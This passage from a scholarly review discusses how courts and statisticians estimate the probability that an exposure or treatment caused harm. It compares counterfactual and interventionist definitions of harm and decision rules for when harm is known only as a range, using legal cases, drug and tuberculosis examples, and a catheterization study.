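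Proportional liability makes the defendant pay each plaintiff a share of the damages equal to the probability of causation. If the court uses the minimum of one third, each of the 300 people receives a third of their losses, and the manufacturer pays the equivalent of 100 full awards. That total is right if the chemical never protects anyone and never just makes an illness come sooner. Otherwise it is too low, perhaps by two thirds. Either way, people whose illness the chemical caused receive only a third of what they lost. Compensation schemes for radiation workers also rely on estimates of this probability. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that Korea has calculated it for compensation cases since 2005.

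Market-share liability deals with uncertainty about who made a product. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify the company that had made it. The Supreme Court of California ruled that each company could be held liable in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took. Courts can estimate market shares from sales records, but they cannot learn from any record how often an exposure caused the harm, so market shares would not have helped if the dispute had been over whether DES caused the tumour at all.

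Some courts have relaxed the test of causation. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses Sienkiewicz v. Greif (2011), in which someone exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Exposure at work had raised the risk by about 18%, which guarantees only that the probability of necessity was at least 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer fully liable, because it had "materially increased the risk".

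When two exposures act together, even exact probabilities of necessity don't show how to divide the damages. In data that Luo and colleagues use, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Suppose neither exposure ever prevents cancer and there is no confounding. Then, for a smoker with lung cancer who also worked with asbestos, there is an 85% chance that the cancer would not have occurred without smoking, and a 79% chance that it would not have occurred without asbestos. These figures add up to 164% because many such cancers needed both exposures.

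Luo and colleagues divide responsibility equally when the cancer needed both exposures or when either would have been enough. If only one exposure mattered, it gets all the responsibility, and if the cancer would have occurred anyway, neither gets any. On average, smoking is responsible for 51.8% and asbestos for 45.6%, and the remaining 2.7% is background risk. The data do not determine how common each kind of case is, but this doesn't affect the result. Suppose we replace two cancers, one due only to smoking and one due only to asbestos, with one that needed both exposures and one that either would have caused. The four risks stay the same, and each exposure is still responsible for one cancer out of the two. The exact answer therefore depends on the equal split, which is a judgment about fairness, and other ways of dividing responsibility can leave only a range.

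### Sampling error and outcomes with several levels

A study's estimated relative risk may exceed 2 by chance. Suppose 45 of 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 20 of 1,000 unexposed people do. The relative risk is 2.25, and the estimated minimum for the probability of necessity is 56%. To test whether causation is more likely than not, Zhang and colleagues subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimated minimum and check whether the result is above 50%. The result here is about 36%, so the study doesn't show with 95% confidence that causation is more likely than not. With the same rates and 10,000 people in each group, the result would be 49%, still just short of the threshold.

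Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is to make such tests work when investigators use covariates and allow for the possibility that exposure protects some people. Standard methods are invalid in this case because the formula for the minimum, like the bounds on harm, abruptly switches some groups' figures to zero. They solve this problem by assuming a condition on the data that they describe as mild.

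*Tightening Bounds on Probabilities of Causation By Merging Datasets* (Sani and Mastakouri, 2023) shows how to combine a trial with a study of a different treatment and the same outcome. In the basic case, the second study can lower the maximum possible probability of causation but cannot raise the minimum. It could therefore help a defendant, but not a plaintiff who needs to prove that causation is more likely than not.

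Outcomes with more than two levels require stronger assumptions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, analyse data on an American job training programme, classing participants' income as none, medium or high. They ask how likely it is that a trained participant with a medium income would have had none without the training. Without assumptions about how a person's income with training relates to their income without it, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that training never lowers anyone's income narrows the range to 31–89%. To get a single figure, 89%, they also have to assume that training never takes anyone from no income to a high one. The data can refute that assumption but cannot confirm it.

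### When something else would have caused the same outcome

In all these calculations, the action counts as the cause only if the outcome would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet clearly killed him, but if the outcome is whether he survives the day, it fails the test because the shell would have killed him anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can.

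Treatment 2 presents the same problem: it kills every patient who dies after taking it, but its probability of necessity is only 50%.

Theories of actual causation are meant to identify what caused an outcome in a particular case. Beckers and colleagues use a definition that Halpern developed from earlier work with Pearl. It keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some other facts as they actually were while we change the action. For the allergic patient, we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them. If we then take away the drug, the patient lives, so the drug caused the death. The definition also requires that the action and the outcome actually occurred, and that the stated cause contains no unnecessary parts.

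Beckers and colleagues build their definition of harm on this. An action harms someone if

- the actual outcome is worse for them than a default level of well-being; and
- taking that action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to a worse outcome. The allergic patient's death meets all three conditions if being alive is the default.

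*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies the same approach to the two treatments and gets different figures. With recovery as the default, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients rather than 10%, because it causes every death that follows it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. This is because 20% of patients die after treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them if the effects of the two treatments are independent. Trials of the two treatments cannot confirm that independence, and without it the figure for treatment 1 could be anything from 0 to 20%.

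Richens and colleagues object that the definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. The 16% figure supports this objection, since the doctor who chose treatment 1 failed to save these patients, but the disease killed them. Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which seems wrong when effective treatments exist. This is a good reason to question that default in this case, but it doesn't show that treatment 1 harmed anyone.

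### What a mechanical check takes for granted

Their definition is precise enough for a computer to apply, given a causal model, the values of the background variables, the person's preferences and a default. The calculation can take a very long time in general, but Beckers and colleagues expect most relevant models to be small. Getting the inputs right is harder. The definition applies to one model with one setting of the background variables, so it assumes no uncertainty about either.

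One example of how much depends on the model is an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, but doing nothing would have injured him more severely.

The manufacturer's model has only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. To check for causation, we suppose that Bob's car had not steered into the fence, while holding fixed that it did not hit the other vehicle. Bob would then have been unhurt, so the car harmed him. The harm was not strict, because in reality doing nothing would have been worse. Bob's model has a third option, alerting him, and he believes he would then have swerved around the vehicle. If he is right, the car harmed him strictly. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute and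 don't expect there to be a single correct model. The definition helps by showing that the two sides disagree about which options the car had and what Bob would have done.

The choice of model can reverse our conclusion about whether the drug harmed the patient who took it and died. Suppose we compare the drug only with no treatment. If it works like treatment 1, it had no effect on this patient and the disease killed them, so the drug did no harm. If it works like treatment 2, it harmed them by killing them. Both models fit the trial perfectly, and a program given either one would return a definite answer.

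Other evidence, such as an autopsy that reveals an allergic reaction, can sometimes show that the drug killed the patient, even though nobody can tell whether the disease would have done so. In such cases, actual causation is easier to establish than the probability of necessity, because it depends on how the patient died and not on how long they would otherwise have lived. But many illnesses show no sign of what caused them. A leukaemia caused by radiation, for example, may look the same as any other. If the only evidence is the trial and the fact that the patient took the drug and died, the probability that the drug killed them could again be anything from 0 to 1.

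## Should harm be defined by quantities that data can settle?

Some statisticians would drop the counterfactual definition of harm instead of trying to estimate harm under it. They would count an action as harmful only if it lowers people's expected outcome, which a trial can measure.

Sarvet and Stensrud call this interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if, among patients who share that patient's relevant characteristics, expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it. The relevant characteristics are those that the doctor can observe beforehand and for which it is clear whether the treatment helps or hurts on average. Utility measures how good an outcome is. It can include the cost of the treatment, but it depends only on what happens under the action taken, not on what would have happened otherwise.

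In the running example, both treatments raise the recovery rate, so neither does interventionist harm, although treatment 2 counterfactually harms 10% of patients.

### The case for expected outcomes

The simplest argument for the interventionist definition is that more patients recover when doctors use it to make decisions. Suppose 49% of a group of similar patients recover if treated and 21% if not. If doctors treat all of them, 49% recover, and no other rule that uses the same information does better. Dawid and Senn conclude in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that whenever a concern for counterfactual harm changes the decision, fewer patients recover.

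Dawid and Senn consider the men in Mueller and Pearl's invented drug example, where the drug saves 49% and kills 21%. A doctor might take "first, do no harm" to mean that harm counts three times as much as benefit. Three times 21 is more than 49, so the doctor would withhold the drug, and 28 more men in every hundred would die. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical, and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they promote neither approach, agree that in general "more people will die" if policymakers adopt the counterfactual one.

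A defender of the counterfactual standard can reply that deaths are not all alike, because killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that patients almost never learn whether the treatment saved them, harmed them or made no difference. So although anyone can count deaths, nobody can tell, even afterwards, how well a patient did by that standard, or check by direct observation which of two policies did better by it.

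They also argue that medical ethics fits the interventionist definition better than it seems. In a standard textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress extend the duty not to harm to include not imposing risks, and a doctor fulfils that duty by following a standard of due care. Clinical trials often set this standard by comparing average outcomes. If two treatments do equally well on average, a doctor may give either without fault, even if some patients would survive only with one and some only with the other. This shows that doctors may ignore such differences when they can't detect them, but it doesn't show that they should ignore differences they can detect.

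Sarvet and Stensrud are less convincing on the law. They suggest that courts could do without counterfactuals if liability required certainty that the patient would have survived but for the doctor's action. That certainty exists only when the risk of death is 100% with the action and 0% without it, and a trial can measure both risks. But a court that asks whether causation is more likely than not needs the probability of necessity, which usually can't be determined from those risks.

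In their rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud prove that data can show counterfactual harm exactly when they can show interventionist harm, provided that both analyses use the same information, including which treatment each person would have chosen. This is because the lower bound on counterfactual harm exceeds zero only if the treatment lowers some group's recovery rate. Comparing averages within the right groups will therefore detect any harm that counterfactual reasoning can detect.

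The result is about detecting harm, not how much weight to give it. Treatment 2 raises the average recovery rate, so neither analysis detects that the treatment harms anyone unless some observable characteristic identifies the allergic patients. If a pharmacologist then discovered how the treatment works, the two sides would still disagree about what to do.

### What averages leave out

Doctors who prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2 know that the survival rates are equal, but they care about why patients die. Expected utility can't capture this preference because, as Richens and colleagues prove, an action's gain in expected utility over the default action always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 adds 10 percentage points of benefit and 10 of harm. Anyone who maximizes expected utility accepts more harm whenever the benefit rises by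 the same amount, and so has no reason to prefer either treatment.

Preferring treatment 1 doesn't lower the survival rate. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has less expected harm and at least as much expected utility. If utility is survival, a doctor who refuses only strictly harmful treatments never has to accept a lower survival rate. Dawid and Senn's arithmetic is therefore an argument against rules that accept lower survival to avoid harm, but not against using harm to choose between treatments that are otherwise equally good.

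An objective can count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 without using counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues call this kind of objective factual. It scores each case using only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, and the agent maximizes the average score. Most objectives in machine learning are factual, including costs, rewards and ratings from human users. According to their theorem, for any factual objective there is some change in the environment after which maximizing it can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment.

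To see why, suppose that an agent must choose between drugs A and B. In one environment, A is harmless, like treatment 1, and B kills allergic patients, like treatment 2. In another, the roles are reversed. The recovery rates are the same in both environments, so a factual objective gives each drug the same score in both. If one drug scores higher, the agent chooses it even in the environment where it needlessly kills patients. If the scores are equal, nothing stops the agent from choosing the harmful drug in either environment. Adding a penalty for deaths after B protects patients only in the environment where B is the harmful drug.

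The theorem's main condition is that outcomes matter to the person affected. There must be a default and at least two other actions, and the best outcome under each of these actions must be better than the worst outcome under any of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this condition. The change in the environment affects only how outcomes arise from actions. When the objective is the person's own utility, the default and one other action are enough. Richens and colleagues construct an environment where the two have the same expected utility, so a utility maximizer is indifferent between them even though the non-default action does some harm.

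Richens and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe agents with factual objectives as guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes. Their definition counts a tie in the scores as a failure, although an agent might break the tie the right way. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely such a change is. Its proof compares scores for particular pairs of options, so it assumes that the agent must choose between them. An agent with a factual objective that always favoured the default would never be strictly harmful, because the default does no harm by definition, but it would also never help anyone.

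The greatest limitation is that a harm-averse agent can't tell from outcome data which environment it is in either. Richens and colleagues prove that maximizing expected utility minus a penalty for harm is never strictly harmful, but the agent needs the true causal model to calculate that penalty. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding needless harm takes knowledge that outcome statistics don't contain, but it doesn't show how to get it. For the two drugs, that knowledge might come from biochemistry or autopsies.

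Where the causal structure is clear, a counterfactual objective has an advantage. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could ruin her. One that also penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Its penalty includes market risk that Alice would have faced anyway. An assistant that instead penalizes only harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return, and makes the clever trade if the penalty is large enough.

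### Russian roulette

Giving extra weight to harm can also produce absurd advice. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine someone who has to play the game with one of two guns, each loaded with one bullet. The usual gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven, so switching is obviously better because it raises the probability of survival from 5/6 to 6/7.

Suppose that the two spins are independent and that we count a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a life saved by switching is good. There is a 6/42 chance that the player would die with the usual gun but survive with the alternative, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. In all other cases, switching makes no difference. If saving the player is worth 0.5 and killing the player is worth −1, the expected utility of switching is

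0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21.

The player should therefore keep the deadlier gun. The same thing happens whenever harm counts for more than 1.2 times as much as benefit.

The result depends on how the two outcomes are correlated. If switching would kill a share h of players, it would save h + 1/42, and its expected utility would be 1/84 − h/2, which is positive only if h is below 1/42. The two survival rates allow any h from 0 to 1/7, and if the spins are independent, h is 5/42. Independence is a natural assumption for a game of chance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which seeks a compromise between Pearl's and Dawid's views of counterfactuals, also assumes it.

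Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the assumption that each player has a fixed outcome with each gun, which treats the result of a spin as a personal trait. They propose treating each potential outcome as random, valuing each gun by its probability of survival, and only then applying the extra weight on losses. Switching raises everyone's chance of survival, so there are no losses to weight, and the utility of switching is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6), or 1/84. The formula above gives the same value when h is zero.

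Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the game with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails for the sixth of the population who have a genetic condition. A new one fails for the seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in the game, but switching would kill particular people whom the current antidote would have saved. They think that extra weight on harm may be reasonable here. They then blur the distinction by imagining a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed, yet it is as arbitrary as a spin. They conclude that the right model depends on why we wanted to give harm extra weight.

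Their distinction is hard to defend from the patient's point of view. A patient who doesn't know their own genes has a 5/6 chance of survival with the current antidote and a 6/7 chance with the new one, just as in the game, and would presumably want the new one. Any reason to keep the current antidote has to come from elsewhere, such as a belief that officials should not decide who dies.

Koch and colleagues defend the extra weight by applying the same numbers to their bail example, in which cash bail prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes. A judge might reasonably release people because harm the state causes by coercion seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. But bail also burdens people whose behaviour it doesn't change. If that burden is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, an ordinary utility that includes it also favours release. The example shows that it can be sensible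 to prefer the option with the lower success rate, but not that we need counterfactuals to explain why.

Their criticism of Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is stronger. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, the utility of switching can equally be written as 0.5 × (1 − y0) × y1 − y0 × (1 − y1), where y0 is the outcome with the usual gun and y1 the outcome with the alternative. Inserting the survival probabilities into this formula gives −1/21 again, so the remedy's result depends on how we write the utility. Koch and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the remedy gives the same advice as some ordinary utility whenever there are only two options, which means it avoids the absurd result by removing the special concern for harm.

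### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Another objection arises when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, consider three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They score the possible outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects.

| Option | Outcomes, with their scores | Expected score |
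|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors replace the current option with a new one if the new one benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest, so doctors adopt them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3, so doctors switch again. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so doctors should stop treating, which returns them to where they started. More data would not break this cycle, because it appears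 for every way of pairing the outcomes that the trials allow, although some comparisons are ties at the extremes.

The expected scores are all 3.5, so none of the options does interventionist harm compared with any other. Expected utility can't rank options in a circle, because it gives each option a single number, but that number depends on the scale. Sawant and Stensrud show that strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last if the six outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and that the order reverses if they score 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. A suitable scale can produce any order. The interventionist definition avoids the unobservable pairing, but it still needs a judgment about how bad each outcome is, which no trial can provide.

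The decision rule produces the circle because it counts every harm equally and changes the default from one comparison to the next. Equal counting lets a move from a cure with side effects to a cure without them offset a move from a cure to drug-resistant disease. Richens and colleagues' version of harm avoids both problems, because it measures how much worse off each person is and compares every option with the same default. Each option then has a single score, such as expected utility minus a penalty for harm, so the ranking can't be circular. The example is therefore a strong objection to counting harmed patients in a series of head-to-head comparisons, but a much weaker one to counterfactual harm in general.

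Fixing the default creates its own problem, because the ranking then depends on which default is chosen. If no treatment remains the default, weak antibiotics never replace strong ones under the doctors' rule, because the weak ones harm more patients than they benefit. If strong antibiotics are already standard care, it is hard to explain to patients why the decision should depend on a treatment they may no longer receive.

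### Are such preferences coherent?

The circle matters because of a classic result about rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone's preferences among uncertain prospects amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: the person can rank any two prospects;
- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
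- independence: mixing both of two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better;
- continuity: small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that utilities which depend on unrealized outcomes violate these axioms, and Sawant and Stensrud's circle violates transitivity. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on how we define a prospect. If it is a probability distribution over what actually happens, the critics are right that violations can occur. But we can also define a prospect as an action together with the outcomes a person would have under every available action. Koch and colleagues show that preferences over prospects defined this way satisfy all four axioms if and only if they maximize the expected value of a counterfactual utility. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's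 theorem to these redefined prospects.

Under this approach, the doctors' three comparisons do not contradict each other. Choosing strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment is a different prospect from choosing them when the alternative is weak antibiotics, because the unrealized outcomes differ. The circle appears only when we drop the unrealized outcomes and treat the three comparisons as a single ranking. Koch and colleagues call this a menu-dependent projection, because each comparison depends only on the options on the current menu. They recommend judging all three treatments together, which always produces a transitive ranking, although it may still violate independence.

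This too can give odd results. Suppose that we score each treatment by how many of the other two it would beat in the same patient, on average, and that the outcomes are independent. Leaving the patient untreated scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. But strong antibiotics would beat leaving the patient untreated in 7 out of 12 patients, so they would come first if weak antibiotics, the worst option, didn't exist.

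Koch and colleagues show that a concern for counterfactual harm is not inconsistent in itself, but they don't show that it is wise. The player who keeps the deadlier gun satisfies all four axioms on the fuller description and is still more likely to die. Coherence also doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know how the outcomes under different treatments are related. Koch and colleagues think that statisticians should let the decision-maker choose the utility, then work out which action is best for that utility and how certain the answer is.

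They add that people seem to care about unrealized outcomes. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility for money fits both choices, because the second pair offers the same prizes with both probabilities divided by four. A utility that includes regret at missing a better result can fit them. This helps explain how people behave, but a regulator might prefer not to copy them.

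### Which utilities data can settle

We can estimate the expected value of some counterfactual utilities without knowing how potential outcomes are paired. Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that randomized data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every population if and only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the action and only one potential outcome. This is the same condition as for other averages. It still applies if we only want the difference between two policies, which is all we need to choose between them. The result also holds for observational data if doctors' choices depend only on recorded characteristics and every patient has some chance of each treatment.

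With two-valued outcomes there is a simple test. If a function f(y0, y1) is a sum of one term for y0 and one for y1, then

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0),

because each side contains the same four terms. For harm, y0(1 − y1), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so harm is not additive.

The test also applies to utilities that weigh benefit against harm. Suppose treating a patient is worth b if it saves them, −w if it kills them, and nothing if it makes no difference. The left side is 0 and the right side is b − w, so the utility passes only if b and w are equal. Its expected value is then proportional to the average effect of the treatment. If harm counts for even slightly more than benefit, a trial can't identify the expected utility, although the bounds may still be narrow enough to show whether to treat.

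Additive utilities can include regret, but they offer no real compromise when there are two options. Koch and Imai prove that, in this case, every additive counterfactual utility ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary utility. For example, suppose a doctor scores 1 if the patient survives and loses half a point if the patient would have survived under the other choice. The score is y(chosen) − 0.5 × y(other). Adding 0.5 × (y0 + y1) can't affect the decision, because that amount is the same whichever action the doctor chooses. The total is then 1.5 × y(chosen), so the doctor gets the best expected score by maximizing the patient's chance of survival.

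The equivalence no longer holds with three options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention, which prevents any new crime. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no new crime under supervision. This regret depends on only one potential outcome, so a trial can identify how often it applies.

Suppose a crime counts as a loss of 1, detention as a loss of 0.2, and detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision as a further loss of 0.3. If 40% of defendants would commit a crime when released, the average loss from release is 0.4. If half would commit no crime under supervision, the average loss from detention is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, so detention is better than release. If 90% would commit no crime under supervision, the loss is 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.47, so detention is worse. An ordinary utility can't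 reproduce this reversal, because it depends only on the results of release and detention themselves, which are the same in both cases.

Data can therefore settle some questions about harm, such as how often a judge detains people who didn't need it, but not how often release leads to a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that depends on two potential outcomes in the same person. Koch and Imai also show that with binary outcomes, every counterfactual utility becomes additive under a monotonicity assumption. For a treatment, however, monotonicity means assuming in advance that it never harms anyone, or that it never helps anyone.

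Koch and colleagues identify the axiom that separates additive utilities from other counterfactual utilities. It requires indifference to how potential outcomes are combined within each person, as long as the frequency of each outcome stays the same. Anyone who accepts it must be indifferent between treatment 1 and treatment 2, so if a doctor prefers treatment 1 because it never kills anyone, no trial of the two treatments can guide that preference.

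## What should a harm constraint do when the harm is known only as a range?

A regulator has to approve or reject a treatment even when a trial shows only that it harms between 0 and 20% of patients. In the running example, the regulator knows that rejecting the treatment would mean 30 more deaths in every hundred patients, because treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. But the regulator doesn't know whether the treatment kills no one, like treatment 1, or kills some patients who would have recovered without it, like treatment 2.

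### Who has to prove what

Suppose the law forbids treatments that harm more than 10% of patients. A cautious regulator compares this limit with the worst-case harm, the largest harm compatible with the data. That is 20% for both treatments, so the regulator rejects both. But both are legal, since treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms exactly 10%. A permissive regulator acts only on proven harm, the smallest harm compatible with the data. That is zero for both treatments, so this regulator approves both, and would still approve treatment 2 if the limit were 5%, even though it harms 10% of patients.

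The cautious regulator puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat, and the permissive one puts it on whoever objects. Jin and Egami (2026) take the cautious approach in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. For each new patient, their method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm that patient, and recommends treatment only if it rejects that hypothesis.

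Drug companies already bear the burden of proof, but usually only for an average effect, which a large enough trial can establish. With trial data alone, and no information about patients' characteristics, a company can meet a 10% worst-case limit only if at most 10% of patients recover untreated or at least 90% recover with treatment. The cautious rule therefore favours drugs for diseases that are nearly always fatal and drugs that nearly always work. With a limit of zero, it would forbid almost every drug. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) describe requiring a policy to harm nobody as often unrealistic.

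The permissive rule has the opposite weakness. It limits only proven harm, and data can prove harm only in groups whose recovery rate the treatment lowers. A doctor who maximizes recovery within each group already withholds the treatment from those groups, so the rule never constrains that doctor.

### Putting a price on harm

A regulator can weigh harm against benefit instead of setting a limit. Richens and colleagues do this with a harm-penalized utility, which is the ordinary utility minus λ times the harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent considers only the ordinary utility. At higher values, it accepts an action over the default only if the benefit is at least (1 + λ) times the harm. For example, a doctor with a λ of 2 accepts a treatment only if it saves at least three lives for each death it causes.

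If the treatment in the running example harms a share h of patients, treating is worth 0.3 − λh more than not treating. For treatment 1 this is 0.3, whatever λ is. For treatment 2 it is 0.3 − 0.1λ, so a regulator who knew how treatment 2 worked would approve it only if λ were below 3. The penalty is not additive in the two potential outcomes, so the regulator cannot learn from a trial which of these values is right.

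For agents that lack a causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm in the penalty with its upper bound. They write the bound for a patient who has died after treatment. As with the probability of necessity, it is the largest possible probability of harm divided by the probability of dying if treated:

min(P(Y(0) = 1), P(Y(1) = 0)) / P(Y(1) = 0).

This upper bound is the smaller of 1 and P(Y(0) = 1) / P(Y(1) = 0). In the running example the ratio is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, so the bound is 1. Since 20% of treated patients die, the treatment harms at most 20% of all patients, as before.

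The formula printed in Richens and colleagues' appendix appears to have this ratio upside down. It would give 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and limit the harm to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8% of patients. That can't be an upper bound, because treatment 2 harms 10%. An agent using the printed formula would accept treatment 2 at any λ up to 3.75, although it should refuse it above 3. Richens and colleagues start from a correct inequality, so this looks like a slip in the algebra and doesn't affect their proposal.

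With the correct bound, treating is worth at least 0.3 − 0.2λ, and the agent treats only if λ is below 1.5. Richens and colleagues say that this guarantees the intended ratio of benefit to harm. This is true when the alternative is the default action, since any treatment that passes with the largest possible harm also passes with the true harm. The guarantee doesn't hold for choices between two treatments. Suppose a third treatment also cures 80% of patients, and pharmacologists know that it harms exactly 15%. An agent that uses upper bounds will prefer it to treatment 1, whose harm could be 20% as far as the agent knows. The agent will needlessly harm 15% of patients, because treatment 1 saves just as many and harms none.

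### Minimizing the largest regret

The worst-case rule is based on how bad treating might be and leaves out how bad it might be not to treat. Regret includes both, because it measures how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice someone could have made knowing the true harm.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. If the regulator rejects the treatment, the largest regret is 0.3, which occurs if the treatment is harmless. If the regulator approves it, the largest regret occurs if it harms 20% of patients, and is 0.2λ − 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The regulator therefore approves if 0.2λ − 0.3 is less than 0.3, that is, when λ is below 3. At λ = 2, for example, the largest regret is 0.1 for approval and 0.3 for rejection, so the regulator approves, although the worst-case rule would reject.

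The regulator would reach the same decision by assuming a harm of 10%, the middle of the range. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, points out that this holds generally for a yes-or-no choice. Cui compares several classical rules for deciding when data give only a range. One of them, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Equal weights give minimax regret, and putting all the weight on the worst case gives the worst-case rule. Cui concludes that no rule is best by every standard.

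Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, extend the idea to policies that treat some patients and not others. They assign a gain to saving a patient and a possibly larger loss to harming one. For each policy, they calculate how much worse it could do than a comparison policy, given the range of possible harm in each group of similar patients, and they choose the policy with the smallest shortfall.

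The result depends on the comparison policy, so choosing that policy means choosing who bears the burden of proof. If the policy is to treat nobody, the method gives the worst-case rule, which in the running example treats only when λ is below 1.5. If the policy is to treat everybody, the method treats at any λ of zero or more, because the harm might be zero. This matches the rule that counts only proven harm. Comparing with an "oracle" that knows the true probability of harm in every group gives minimax regret.

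Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that choosing the best worst case doesn't settle which rule to use, because the answer depends on how we score withholding treatment. If withholding always scores zero, maximizing the lowest possible expected utility gives the most cautious rule. If withholding instead counts as a loss when treatment would have saved the patient and a gain when it would have killed them, the same principle gives the boldest rule, because the worst case is then that the treatment is harmless and patients die for lack of it.

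Once the bounds replace the unknown harm, the calculation needs only recovery rates, which can be estimated from data. To find the minimax-regret policy, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate which patients are more likely to recover with treatment and which patients the worst-case rule would treat. They also estimate whether a group has more patients who would recover with or without treatment than patients who would not recover in either case, because this determines which of the two recovery rates sets the upper bound on harm. Standard software can then compute the policy from these estimates.

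### Catheters in intensive care

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. They used records of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. Patients were not randomly assigned to it, so the analysis assumes that the recorded characteristics account for all the confounding. On average, the procedure seemed to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, but it may have saved some patients by leading to the right treatment.

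They first considered simple policies based on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and on whether the patient had an order not to be resuscitated. When harm and benefit counted equally, the best such policy used the catheter only for patients who had no such order and whose chance of survival was below about 50%. As the weight on harm doubled, this threshold fell under the worst-case rule until no patient qualified for the catheter. The minimax-regret threshold also fell, but less far.

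They then used ten clinical variables to build small decision trees. A policy that catheterized almost nobody could have denied a useful procedure to as many as 25% of patients, while one that catheterized almost everybody could have harmed as many as 30%. The policy with equal weights could have harmed up to 6% and failed to help just over 18%, and it had the lowest estimated mortality of the three. Avoiding almost all possible harm would therefore have led to more deaths than the equal-weights policy, even though catheterization raised mortality on average.

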